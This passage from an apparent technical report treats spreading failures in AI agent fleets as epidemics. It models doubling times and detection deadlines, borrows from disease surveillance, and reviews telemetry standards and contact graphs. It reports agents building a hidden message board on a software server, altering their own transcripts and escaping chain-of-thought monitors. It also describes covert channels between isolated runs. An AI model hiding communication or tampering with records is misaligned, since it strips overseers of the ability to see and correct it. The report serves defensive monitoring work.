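With k = 5 and an ASR of 0.40, βc is ln 3, or about 1.10. Cleaning 5% of affected agents per cycle gives a γc of 0.05, which leaves about 95% of the population affected. Cleaning 50% gives a γc of 0.69 and leaves about 37% affected. The spread ends only when γc is at least βc. For that, the fraction of affected agents cleaned per cycle, γ, must be at least k·ASR/(1 + k·ASR), which is two thirds in this case.

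| Share of affected agents cleaned per cycle | Left affected, ASR 0.40 | Left affected, ASR 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 37% | 58% |
| 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 81% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot contain such an outbreak. Their formula does not quite support this, since fast enough cleaning would end the outbreak. The speed required depends on the length of a cycle, which the model does not specify.

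*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week trial of OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory and gives one clue to how long a cycle lasts. OpenClaw wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default. If that is one cycle, then at an ASR of 0.40 and 5% cleaning, the number of affected agents would double about every 20 minutes early on, and the operator would have to clean two thirds of them every half hour to stop the growth. If a cycle is a day, the number would double about every 16 hours, and daily cleaning might be enough. People started most of the agents' actions in the trial, so doubling every 20 minutes is probably near the fast end of the range.

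The projection also depends on what counts as success. The 40% for Kimi-K2.5 includes repeated attempts, and only 22% of first attempts succeeded. With that lower figure, cleaning half of the affected agents per cycle would leave about 7% affected instead of 37%. However, counting only successes understates the spread, because it leaves out agents that passed the instruction on without running it. In the Kimi-K2.5 trials, 55% reached the stage of passing it on. An alarm that responded only to harmful actions would miss agents that spread the instruction without running it.

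All of this comes from a model, not from observed outbreaks. Zhang and colleagues assumed the five contacts per cycle and even mixing, and the longest chains they tested had five hops. They expect real outbreaks to be slower, because ordinary messages would dilute the attack and people might step in. Uneven contact can also limit spread. In the 30-agent groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, some assistants never opened an affected document. But those groups were too small to rule out exponential growth in a large fleet. Planning for exponential growth is safer, because if growth turns out to be linear, the alarm only comes earlier than necessary.

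### Setting a detection deadline

Suppose the operator of the example fleet wants to stop an outbreak before it affects 1,000 of the 10,000 agents. The number affected doubles every three hours, so growing from one agent to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, or 30 hours.

The alarm has to come earlier than that, because the failure goes on spreading during the response. If it takes six hours to confirm the alarm, decide what to do and cut off the spread, the number affected will double twice more. The alarm must therefore come before about 250 agents are affected, which is 24 hours after the start. In general:

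affected agents at the latest useful alarm = limit × 2^(−response time / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Time from 1 to 1,000 agents | Doublings during a six-hour response | Alarm needed before | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 36 | No alarm is early enough | None left |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 6 | 16 agents | 4 hours |
| 3 hours | 30 hours | 2 | 250 agents | 24 hours |
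| 3 days | 30 days | 0.08 | 944 agents | 29.6 days |

With a doubling time of ten minutes, no detector could make a six-hour response fast enough. Even if the alarm went off when the first agent was affected, the S-shaped formula predicts that 99% of the fleet would be affected about three hours and 20 minutes later. The operator would have to cut the response to half an hour, which almost certainly means automating part of it, and would then need the alarm before 125 agents were affected, about 70 minutes after the start. Limiting how often agents can contact one another might also slow the spread enough for humans to respond in time.

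With a doubling time of three days, the main difficulty is paying attention. The operator could take a week to respond and still stay under the limit if the alarm came before day 23, when about 200 agents would be affected. A failure that spreads through documents might be this slow. The doubling time estimated for the shared-document groups was 14 steps, which would be nearly three days if assistants took five steps a day.

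An operator seldom knows when an outbreak began, so the number of affected agents is a more practical deadline than the hours since the start. This deadline also stays the same however many seeds there were. Three seeds instead of one would bring the 24-hour mark forward by nearly five hours, but the alarm would still have to come before 250 agents were affected. Each extra three hours of response time halves the 250-agent deadline, and so does halving the limit.

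The doubling time is harder to know in advance, and it can change during an outbreak, as it did on the OpenAI board. It makes sense to calculate a separate deadline for each carrier. If a fleet's agents exchange direct messages every few minutes and documents every few days, failures that spread through messages could need an automatic response, while a person could handle those that spread through documents.

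Agents may also be affected for some time before they show symptoms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced ordinary errors through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first symptom (range two to eight). If agents in the example fleet take three hours to show a symptom, only about 125 of the 250 affected at the deadline will have shown one. An operator who waited to see 250 would raise the alarm three hours late, with nearly 500 agents already affected. By the end of the six-hour response, about 1,700 would be affected.

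## What disease surveillance offers, and where the comparison fails

Health agencies also have to detect outbreaks among people who are infected but don't yet have symptoms. They combine several methods because the most accurate ones tend to be slow. Most of these methods have a rough counterpart for AI agents, but a delay that is tolerable for measles could be long enough for an operator to lose the whole fleet.

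### Five ways to look for an outbreak

Most surveillance starts with case reports. In the United States, doctors and laboratories report cases of certain diseases to local health departments, which pass them on to state and national agencies. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, 2004) calls this the foundation of the country's infectious disease surveillance. A confirmed case is good evidence, but it comes late. In a study of *Shigella*, a bowel infection, cited in 2001 guidelines from the CDC, the US public health agency, officials typically heard about a case 11 days after the first symptoms. By then, the patient could have infected others, who could have passed the infection on.

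Officials can also call doctors and ask whether they have seen any cases. When Kentucky did this for hepatitis A in 1983, it spent about $4,300, found nine extra cases and prevented an estimated seven more by treating those patients' contacts. In another comparison that the CDC cites, asking for reports increased the number of cases reported, but they weren't reported any sooner.

For agents, a case report describes a failure that a user, an employee or an agent has noticed. Reports take little effort to collect, but some agents never file them, as the OpenAI incident showed. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) also points out that calculating a failure rate from reports requires knowing how many agents could have failed.

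Sentinel sites are selected clinics that regularly report how many patients they saw and how many had a given illness. The CDC's flu network recorded 4.5 million visits for flu-like illness among 230 million visits over ten years, according to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). The network's figures arrive one to two weeks late, and a national average can hide a local outbreak. In spring 2009, flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of visits in the national network but at 14.3% of emergency department visits in New York City. The two systems cover different kinds of patient, which may explain some of the gap. An operator of AI agents could similarly check the full records of a selected set of agents, but the benefit would depend heavily on which agents it chose.

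Syndromic surveillance looks for symptoms and behaviour that come before a diagnosis, such as sales of cold medicine or absences from school. New York City's system counts health complaints at emergency departments every day, with a delay of about one day. These early signals are fast but ambiguous. Buehler and colleagues explain that syndromic systems for bioterrorism are not meant to catch single cases or small outbreaks, because the early symptoms are so common. Polio is an exception, because sudden limp paralysis is rare enough for officials to investigate every case.

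Like symptoms of disease, warning signs in an agent fleet vary in how strongly they indicate a problem. A jump in retries or in messages per task could have many innocent causes. But if no agent has a legitimate reason to rewrite another agent's standing instructions, a single such rewrite would justify an investigation.

Pooled sampling uses one test to cover many people. Laboratories that test sewage for viruses can detect infections in people who never see a doctor, though they cannot tell who is infected. An operator could similarly scan a shared message store or file system for suspicious content without first identifying which agents put it there.

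Event-based surveillance follows rumours, news and other informal reports. The CDC's web page *Event-based Surveillance* notes that this method can be used anywhere and can pick up unknown diseases, whereas surveillance that counts standard indicators needs working health services and usually a known disease. An operator's sources would include customer complaints, posts by outsiders and other companies' disclosures. The delay depends on when somebody notices a problem and reports it. Hugging Face's disclosure, for example, reached OpenAI only after the attack was over. Staff also have to sift through many reports that lead nowhere.

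### Polio in sewage

Sewage testing in London gave a clear warning of polio in 2022. Laboratories repeatedly found a type 2 virus derived from the oral vaccine from February to July, according to *Lessons from Vaccine-Related Poliovirus in Israel, UK and USA*. Sewage in New York and Jerusalem contained related viruses, and one unvaccinated person in New York became paralysed.

*Community surveillance after detection of poliovirus in the environment in London* describes tests on 1,251 stool samples from 1,051 children in the autumn and winter after the detection. None contained poliovirus. Up to about 0.3% of such children could still have been carrying it, and the survey covered only children who had gone to a doctor or hospital with an illness. Even so, a health agency that relied on individual tests would have had no sign of the virus.

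Sewage testing does not always give early warning, though. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* found that levels of the COVID-19 virus in sewage peaked 5.2 days before reported cases did. At a school in New York State the lead was one day, too short to stop the first infected person from passing the virus on, according to *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance*. Part of the apparent lead is due to clinics' delay in reporting cases, according to *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*. For polio, the target is to report a finding within 35 days of taking the sewage sample. Laboratories barely meet it, mainly because shipping samples takes so long, according to *The Last Mile in Polio Eradication*.

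The amount of virus in sewage can also be a misleading measure of infections. Panigrahi, Pattnaik and colleagues (2026), in *Wastewater Surveillance for Early Warning of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, reviewed 16 studies and warn that heavy rain dilutes samples, while cold weather slows the breakdown of viral material. People with norovirus shed so much of it that a high reading doesn't always mean many infections. Message stores have similar problems. On a busy day, suspicious messages can make up a smaller share of traffic, and one agent that sends many messages can produce a large share of the suspicious ones, as happened in Microsoft's test. An operator should therefore count distinct senders as well as messages, and compare both with total traffic.

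### Flu in search queries

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out after about a day, much sooner than the CDC's. To build it, Google took the 50 million most common searches and kept the 45 that best matched the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007.

Olson and colleagues found that the estimates fitted those years very well, with an R² of 0.91 (a perfect linear match would score 1). Then the system completely missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. Google revised it that autumn, but in the winter of 2012–13 the new version estimated a national peak of 10.6% of visits, when clinics had recorded 6.1%.

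R² for that winter was still 0.90, because the estimates rose and fell at about the right times even though they were far too high. They also crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the clinical figures did, which someone watching at the time could have taken for an early warning. Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits had changed, and that the epidemics differed from the earlier ones in season, location and the ages affected.

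Google stopped publishing its Flu Trends estimates in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the system's bad reputation is probably undeserved and notes that the best-known critique followed an unusually bad season. But a usually reliable alarm that misses a pandemic has failed when it was most needed.

Indirect signs can drift in the same way among agents. Jiang and Colditz gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks and told them which files they needed. Agents that opened other files in the task folder had about twice the odds of later looking outside the folder during the same task (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). But the share of tasks in which agents opened unneeded files fell from 32% in the first six tasks to 19% in the rest, while the share in which they looked outside the folder stayed at 17% to 19%. An operator who tracked only the opening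 of unneeded files would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

### How to judge a surveillance system

Health agencies judge surveillance partly by its sensitivity, the share of cases or outbreaks that a system detects. The CDC points out that a system with low sensitivity can still show trends if its sensitivity stays constant. If sensitivity changes, the count can rise without an outbreak, so investigators often begin by checking whether a new test or a burst of publicity explains the rise. An operator who upgrades a monitor for AI agents should likewise expect the count of detected failures to rise even if failures are not spreading.

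Predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real. If an operator checks for outbreaks every hour and 1% of checks raise a false alarm, there will be about seven false alarms a month. If the fleet also has one real outbreak a month and the system catches it, only one alarm in eight is real. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms but could delay detection of the real outbreak or miss it. As Buehler and colleagues note, adding a new type of data or a better detection method can improve one measure without worsening the other.

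A surveillance system is representative if its data reflect when, where and among whom cases occur. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors fell short of this because they did not cover the tests where the attack began.

Timeliness is how quickly a surveillance system moves from one step to the next. Buehler and colleagues recommend measuring from exposure to the start of a response, with milestones in between for symptoms, data collection, analysis, the alert and the investigation. In the example fleet, the alarm has to come by hour 24, when 250 agents are affected. If symptoms take three hours to appear, logs take another hour to arrive and the analysis runs an hour after that, the alarm has to be based on evidence from only the 80 or so agents affected by hour 19.

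### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target for outbreak response was proposed in 2021, and the World Health Organization has since adopted it. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible health authority, and another seven days to complete early actions such as laboratory confirmation and advice to the public.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) assessed 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against the target. Detection was on time in 54% of the events, notification in 71% and response in 49%, but only 27% met all three parts. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease.

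Later results are better. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, found that half of 1,435 events in Thailand met the full target. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that 44% of 18 outbreaks in South Sudan did. These studies do not show how much performance has improved, because Bochner and colleagues looked at selected events, while Watakulsin and colleagues looked at all events that met Thailand's reporting criteria. All the figures also somewhat overstate performance, because outbreaks that nobody detects are not counted as failures.

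By this standard, OpenAI detected its agents' message board about a week late, and the leaders in charge of the response learned of it more than a month late. People planning a monitoring system can easily overlook notification, but an alarm is of little use if it reaches a team without the authority to act.

The numbers do not carry over to agents, because fifteen days would allow 120 doublings in the example fleet. A comparable target for that fleet would be 24 hours to detect the spread, one hour to tell somebody who can cut the links between agents, and five hours to cut them.

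### Where agents are easier to monitor

An operator can record far more about agents than a health agency can about people. The Nurses' Health Study tracked smoking and disease in more than 118,000 American women through questionnaires mailed every two years. Jiang and Colditz logged every action their 200 agents took and lost none before the end.

The operator can also pause an agent, save its state and run it again with and without a suspect message. No health agency could ethically do the equivalent with a dangerous virus. One replay is not enough, though, because two agents running on the same model can give different answers to the same task. In a second experiment by Jiang and Colditz, one agent was right and the other wrong in 19% of such pairs. Replays also suit some questions better than others. Jiang and Colditz observe that an agent told to be curious demonstrates only that it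 follows instructions.

These advantages depend on the operator knowing where its agents communicate. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and confirmed that, in one of them, supposedly separate agents could exchange information under the default settings. Even complete logs of the official channels would not have recorded such an exchange. The advantages also apply only within the operator's own systems. Reid and colleagues point out that in open environments no platform sits between the agents, so nobody is automatically in a position to monitor them all.

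### Where the comparison fails

Speed is the most obvious difference. A one-day delay is excellent for a health agency but too long when a failure doubles every ten minutes. Much of the delay in disease surveillance comes from seeing patients, shipping samples and filling in forms. Operators of AI agents can avoid most of those delays, and theirs are more likely to come from batch processing and from waiting for a person to read alerts.

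Agents can also be far more alike than people are. Jiang and Colditz compare an agent's model to its genes, and thousands of agents may run the same model. A message that gets past one agent's defences will probably get past many others', and a fault they all share can look like an outbreak. This similarity has some benefit, since testing a few copies against a suspicious message gives a fair idea of how the rest will react.

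The messages that spread failures between agents can change more abruptly than viruses do. *Detection of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 from sewage samples* (Wieczorek, Gad and colleagues, 2025) reports a genetic match between poliovirus found in Polish sewage in late 2024 and samples from Spain, Germany, Finland and the UK. In London, the virus's mutations suggested that it had been spreading for several months. Agents, however, can reword an entire message in a single step, so its wording may not reveal where it came from or how far it has travelled. Monitors need to look for what a message gets agents to do as well as for familiar phrases.

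Recovered agents also lack lasting immunity. Many infections leave people at least partly immune, and 95% to 98% of young children in the London survey area had been vaccinated against polio. Operators should therefore keep monitoring recovered agents and count repeat cases separately, because these suggest that a carrier is still circulating.

Agents may react to surveillance, which has no real parallel in disease. People sometimes avoid tests, but agents, unlike viruses, can read documentation, logs and alerts if they have access to them. Some may also alter their own transcripts, as OpenAI's agents did. An operator should therefore store monitoring records where the agents cannot change them, and treat a sudden silence as a possible sign of failure.

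### Choosing a method

The right monitoring method depends on how fast a failure spreads and whether the spread is visible. Spread is visible if affected agents soon behave unusually, and hidden if they mostly pass the failure on. Operators will seldom know in advance which kind to expect, so they need some monitoring for each combination of fast or slow and visible or hidden spread.

| Kind of spread | Main method | Useful addition | Main weakness |
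|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and visible | Syndromic counts every few minutes, linked to an automatic response | Sentinel agents in the busiest parts of the fleet | False alarms interrupt normal work |
| Fast and hidden | Continuous pooled scans of messages | Sentinel agents whose full records are checked automatically | Reworded messages can slip through |
| Slow and visible | Case reports from users, staff and agents | Event-based surveillance, including other operators' warnings | Separate teams may each see only one case |
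| Slow and hidden | Regular pooled scans of shared files and saved memories | Random audits of individual agents | A carrier can lie unused for weeks and then spread between scans |

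## What agent platforms and protocols record

To find a spreading failure, an operator needs records of what its agents read, write and send. As of late 2026, many agent products can produce these records in a common format. But the format is unfinished, and by default it leaves out much of what the operator would need to trace a failure, including the text of messages and the names of files that agents open.

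Programs emit three main kinds of telemetry. Metrics are measurements tracked over time, such as model calls per minute. Logs are timestamped records of individual events. Traces link the steps of one task, even when several programs take part. Each step is called a span and has a name, a start time, an end time and usually a parent, which is the step that started it.

Tracing software normally sends a span only after the step it records has finished. If an agent spends 12 hours on a task, the operator sees its tool calls as they finish but gets the span for the whole task only at the end. An abrupt shutdown can destroy any spans the program has not sent. Latitude's *Memory tracing*, a guide to one monitoring platform, therefore tells developers of short-lived scripts to send any unsent spans before the script exits.

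### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. Its semantic conventions standardize field names so one monitoring tool can read records from many products. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for an agent's ID, name and version, the conversation it is in, and the model.

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a program requests and the model that responds, because the requested name may be more general. A request for "gpt-4", for example, might get a reply from "gpt-4-0613". The response name is more useful to an investigator, since a provider can switch a general name to a new version overnight. OpenTelemetry requires the requested name whenever it is available, but only recommends recording the response name.

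Each tool call has its own span, which records the tool's name and an id for the call. The arguments and results are opt-in, as are the agent's instructions and the messages it receives and produces. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives three reasons for leaving content out by default: storage costs, regulation, and the need to control access to users' data separately from operational data. With the defaults, an operator might learn that an agent ran a tool called "read_file" for 40 milliseconds, but not which file it read.

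OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Their status is still "Development". The current version covers memory, planning and workflows as well as model and tool calls.

OpenTelemetry tells existing software not to switch to newer conventions by default, so two programs in one fleet may record the same information under different names. For example, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of fields, replaces `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` as the field for the company that provides the model. A search for the new name would miss every agent that still uses the old one, so a software update could look like a sudden change in the fleet's behaviour.

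### Whether a trace survives a hand-off

A trace continues from one program to another only if the first passes on an identifier and the second uses it. The usual format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its main field, `traceparent`, contains a 32-character id for the trace, a 16-character id for the calling step and a flag for whether the caller may have recorded trace data. A second field, `tracestate`, holds data for particular tracing products. A companion standard called Baggage carries any labels the operator chooses, such as an agent's id, but an outside company that receives the request can read them.

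The W3C standard lets a receiving organisation discard the incoming id and start a new trace, which some do at the edge of their networks for security. The receiver's spans stay in its own systems even if it keeps the id. Two companies can use a shared id to match their records, but only if they agree to.

Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to programs that supply tools and data. A revision dated 28 July 2026 fixed the names under which requests carry the W3C fields (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A trace can now follow a tool call from the agent's application to an MCP server and on to whatever that server calls. The protocol documents this as a convention but does not require it.

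Support for trace context depends on the software developers use. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the Ruby toolkit passes the trace context fields through unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system. According to the agent framework Strands Agents, version 2 of the Python package passes on trace context automatically, while version 1 needs server-side patches. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* states that developers using the TypeScript toolkit have to opt in before their programs use the new revision at all. An operator therefore can't assume that traces will connect just because everything in the fleet uses MCP.

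The same revision removed the session id. Under the previous version, a server could give each client an id to send with every later request, and OpenTelemetry had a field for recording it, so an investigator could group the requests from one session. Now a server that needs to keep information between calls gives the model a handle, such as a shopping-basket number, and the model sends it back as a tool argument.

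This makes the connection visible to the model but hides it from default telemetry, which omits tool arguments. It could also create new connections between agents. If one agent passes its handle to another, both may be able to read and change the same stored data. The only sign in the records would be the same handle in both agents' tool arguments.

Each MCP request now carries the name and version of the program that sent it. This helps only a little, because the name identifies an application and thousands of agents might run inside the same one. Web requests must also name the method and tool in their headers, so an operator can count how often agents use each tool without opening the requests. This reduces processing and helps protect privacy.

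The list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies that if a connection breaks during a response, the client must resend the request under a new id. One intended action can then be counted as two requests, so a network fault could look like a burst of unusual activity.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is a protocol for requests between agents, including agents from different companies. Each task and message has an id, and related tasks share a context id. A task also has a status, such as working, completed or cancelled. A2A lets agents cooperate without revealing their memory, tools or reasoning, so the calling agent sees what the other agent returned but not what it read. Its guidance recommends passing the W3C fields in web headers, but the protocol doesn't require it.

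Other protocols are adopting the same identifiers. In *Meta Field Propagation Conventions*, Cole proposes a similar arrangement for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

### What three coding products export

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the telemetry available from three widely used coding products:

| Product | Traces | Logs or events | Metrics |
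|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code Copilot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Codex | Not listed | Yes, for API requests, tool calls and sessions | Yes |
| Claude Code | In beta | Yes | Yes |

A Copilot trace has a top-level span for the agent, with a span beneath it for every model call and tool call. The operator has to turn on trace export. By default, the export includes details such as model names, token counts and durations, and a separate setting adds prompts, instructions, tool arguments and results.

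An operator running all three products would get a ready-made tree of steps from Copilot but would have to assemble Codex's steps from log entries. The post recommends this telemetry mainly for finding slow steps, estimating costs and debugging, tasks that rarely require knowing which other agent wrote a file.

### What an investigator can find out

The table matches the questions that an investigator would ask about an affected agent with the fields that could answer them.

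| Question | Where to look | Available by default? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent was it? | Agent id, name and version; conversation id | Yes, if the application supplies them | Copies of one agent may share an id |
| Which model was it running on? | Requested and responding model | Usually | An intermediary may hide the real provider |
| What were its instructions? | System instructions | No | A standard fingerprint for comparing instructions |
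| What did it read? | Data source, retrieved documents, MCP resource address, tool results | Partly; document ids and tool results are opt-in | Files opened through general-purpose tools, unless the operator records arguments |
| Who wrote what it read? | No standard field | No | The author and the version |
| What did it save to memory? | Memory store id, record id and text | Ids, if developers add memory spans; text is opt-in | Memories that the agent saves as ordinary files |
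| What did it pass on? | Output messages and tool arguments | No | A list of everyone who later reads it |
| When did someone stop it? | End of span, error type, finish reason | Partly | Whether the operator quarantined or reset it |

The most serious gap for tracing contagion is that the records don't identify who wrote the text in a message. Recorded messages have a role, such as "user", "assistant" or "tool", but the role shows only how the text reached the model. When an agent opens a file that another agent wrote, the text arrives as a tool result, with the same role as a weather forecast fetched from the web.

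For instructions, an operator could fill the gap by recording a hash, a short code computed from a text that changes whenever the text does. If 200 agents started failing in the same way, the operator could compare hashes to check quickly whether they all had the same instructions, without storing or reading the text. This would be a sensible early check for a common cause, since Vaid traced much of the cheating in coding teams to one sentence in their instructions. Hashing each component of the instructions separately would be better still, because two sets of instructions can share a faulty sentence and differ elsewhere.

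Fields that record stopping are easy to misread. A finish reason of "stop" means the model finished its reply, and the agent may start its next step immediately. The system that stops agents needs to keep its own log so that operators can tell how many affected agents are still active and whether cleanup is keeping up with the spread of the failure. Each entry should give the session, the time and what else the system cleared, such as saved memories or unsent messages.

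### Rebuilding a chain of four agents

Suppose agent A misreads a $400 price on a supplier's web page as $40. It asks agent B to write a summary, which B saves in a shared folder. Agent C reads the summary that afternoon for a different task and saves the price to the team's shared memory. The next morning, agent D finds the price there and places a large order.

| Time | Trace | Agent | What the default span shows | What opt-in capture adds |
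|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 1 | A | Asked agent B for something | The message containing the wrong price |
| Monday 09:01 | 1 | B | Ran a tool, "write_file" | The file's name and text |
| Monday 14:00 | 2 | C | Ran a tool, "read_file" | The file's name and text |
| Monday 14:05 | 2 | C | Updated the record "supplier-prices" in the memory store "team" | The text of the record |
| Tuesday 08:00 | 3 | D | Searched the store "team" and got three records | The ids and text of the three records |

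An investigator would start with D's order and work backwards. D's default span shows that D searched the team's memory, but not which records the search returned, because record ids are part of the content that is captured only on opt-in. If 40 agents had written to that memory during the past week, any of them could be the source.

With content capture on, D's span identifies the record as "supplier-prices". The investigator can then look for the last agent that changed this record before 08:00 on Tuesday, and finds C. This works only if developers have added memory spans for both agents and used the same store and record ids each time. Latitude warns that unstable ids split a store's history.

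Next, the investigator must find out where C got the price. The default spans show only that B wrote some file and C read some file, as hundreds of other agents probably did that day. If the spans also include tool arguments, the investigator can see that the file names match and that B made the last change before C opened the file. If somebody had copied the summary to a new folder in between, the names would no longer match, and the investigator would need the storage system's own history.

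Getting from B to A takes a single lookup, because both agents' spans are in trace 1 and B's span has A's as its parent. The trace id doesn't cover the other two hand-offs, through the document and the saved memory, because C and D were working on separate tasks that began later.

The operator could repair both links by saving the writer's trace and span ids with each version of a file or memory record. When another agent reads that version, its platform would add the saved ids to the new span. OpenTelemetry already supports links between spans in different traces, and developers use them for message queues. In the example, D's span would link to C's and C's to B's, without the operator keeping any text. This works only if the operator controls the file store and the ids stay attached when people copy or export files.

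Even a complete chain shows only that D could have picked up the error from C. D might instead have got the wrong price from one of the other two records. But the links would spare investigators hours of matching file names by hand while the failure spreads.

### Building the contact graph

The same records can form a contact graph for the whole fleet. *Share-Borne AI Virus* uses a graph of agents and individual document versions, which suits agents with no direct connection. An arrow from a version to an agent means the agent read it, and an arrow from an agent to a version means the agent wrote or edited it. A path might run from a report to Alice's assistant, then to a handover document, and then to Bob's assistant.

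Messages and saved memories fit this structure too. A message is a document with a known recipient, and a private memory is a document that only its author reads later. Giving each session its own node in the graph also helps, because one agent can have a clean session and an affected one at the same time. Reading a saved memory then connects an earlier session to a later one.

The graph needs separate versions of each file because the order of reads and writes matters. If C reads a file at 14:00 and B adds an error at 14:30, C has not yet seen the error, but a graph that connected both agents to a single file would wrongly count C as exposed. A failure can spread along a path only if each write comes before the next read.

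Wu and colleagues distinguish paths that agents could use from contacts in which one agent takes in content from another. Operators need both. If 300 agents can access a folder and 12 have opened an affected file in it, the operator should check those 12 first. The other 288 matter for deciding whether to lock the folder, since any of them could open the file next.

### Paths that nobody planned

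Some paths between agents never appear in official records. Wu and colleagues looked for such paths in the 14 test set-ups mentioned earlier. The set-ups came from 15 public repositories and covered agents for coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, and business software. Wu and colleagues read the default settings and published launch instructions, and ran five tests.

The researchers' clearest finding concerned mini-SWE-agent, a program that runs coding agents and can put each one in its own Docker container, an isolated environment on a shared machine. With the default settings, two containers joined the same network. The researchers created three new markers in one container, and the other received all three exactly, although the containers shared no folder. Turning off the second container's network connection blocked the transfer.

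The researchers gave the receiving container the address it needed, and no language model took part. The test shows that information could travel between the runs, but not that agents would discover the path or use it. The operator can easily prevent this by putting each run on its own network.

Results elsewhere varied:

| Set-up | What connected or separated the runs | What the researchers found |
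|---|---|---|
| Harbor | A separate network for each project | A request from one run to another failed |
| Inspect | Templates that turn off networking | The source code specifies no network; the researchers report no transfer test |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | Fresh data for each trial | Two trials had independent data |
| SWE-bench Pro, scoring stage | One workspace for repeated attempts at the same task | One attempt could overwrite another's files |
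| WebArena and related browser tools | Shared websites and accounts | A possible path, although scheduling rules reduce the risk |

In the browser case, an item that one agent leaves on a shared website could reach another agent days later, so runs don't have to overlap in time for one to affect another. The SWE-bench Pro result shows that separating agents while they work is not enough if their results mix afterwards.

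Operators can't tell from a benchmark's name whether its runs are separate, because developers run the same tests on different cloud services, each with its own boundaries. The audit also doesn't show how common such paths are, because its cases were not a random sample and the researchers did not examine companies' private systems.

These paths might not look like communication in a trace. In the Docker case, an operator would see two apparently unrelated traces of ordinary tool calls. OpenAI's agents built their message board on a server meant for installing software. A contact graph drawn only from official messages and shared documents would have missed both channels.

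Missing contacts can also distort estimates of how fast a failure spreads. Suppose the true R is 1.6, but half of the transmissions use an unrecorded path. The graph would give an R of 0.8, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the outbreak was dying out. About half of the new cases would have no visible source. Common-cause failures would also have no source in the graph, but clustering among agents that share a server or network would be evidence of a missing path.

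Wu and colleagues recommend testing for unintended paths between runs by placing a fresh marker in one run and checking whether other runs, including later ones, can read it. Operators can also add records from networks, storage systems and software servers, which do not depend on what the agent's own program reports. The telemetry store is also worth checking, because if agents help engineers debug problems by reading other agents' traces, they can pick up a failure from it.

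### Storage, privacy and retention

Recording everything is expensive, but recording contacts is cheap. Suppose the 10,000 agents in the example fleet each do 20 tasks per day, and each task involves 30 model calls and 30 tool calls. Suppose also that the text in an agent's context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) and that each task involves reading or writing 15 shared items. With 200 bytes for each contact and 1 kilobyte for each span, the totals before compression are:

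| What the operator keeps | One task | Whole fleet, one day | Whole fleet, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts only | 3 KB | 0.6 GB | 18 GB |
| Spans without content | 60 KB | 12 GB | 360 GB |
| Each piece of text once | 400 KB | 80 GB | 2.4 TB |
| All the text sent with every model call | 6 MB | 1.2 TB | 36 TB |

The last row is so large because the input messages field contains the whole chat history, and a long conversation therefore repeats its early messages in every span. Storing each piece of text once would cut the total by a factor of 15. These figures are rough, but the contacts would remain a tiny fraction of the content under almost any assumptions.

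For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. The operator can then let engineers see timings and errors without letting them read customers' messages. The version of the conventions from before the move did not define a common format for these references, so investigators may need a different lookup method for each product.

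Many operators also save money by keeping only a sample of traces. A sample is enough to measure average response times, but it loses most of the links in a contact graph. If a system keeps 10% of traces at random, it keeps both sides of the hand-off from B to C only 1% of the time. The chance of keeping all three traces in the four-agent example is one in 1,000. It makes more sense to keep contacts for every task and sample only the content. OpenTelemetry's design allows this, because the mechanism for sending content to a separate store can run even for spans that sampling discards.

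Leaving out message text does not remove all privacy concerns. A contact graph of personal assistants shows whose documents each employee's assistant reads, and therefore roughly who works with whom. Hashes can also reveal short texts, since someone could guess the text and check whether its hash matches. Computing the hashes with a secret key makes this much harder.

Wang advises operators to decide, before they start capturing content, where they will capture it, what they will filter out, where they may send it, how long they will keep it and who can see it. Latitude lets developers remove sensitive parts of memory records before sending them, but a filter may also remove the sentence that spread the failure.

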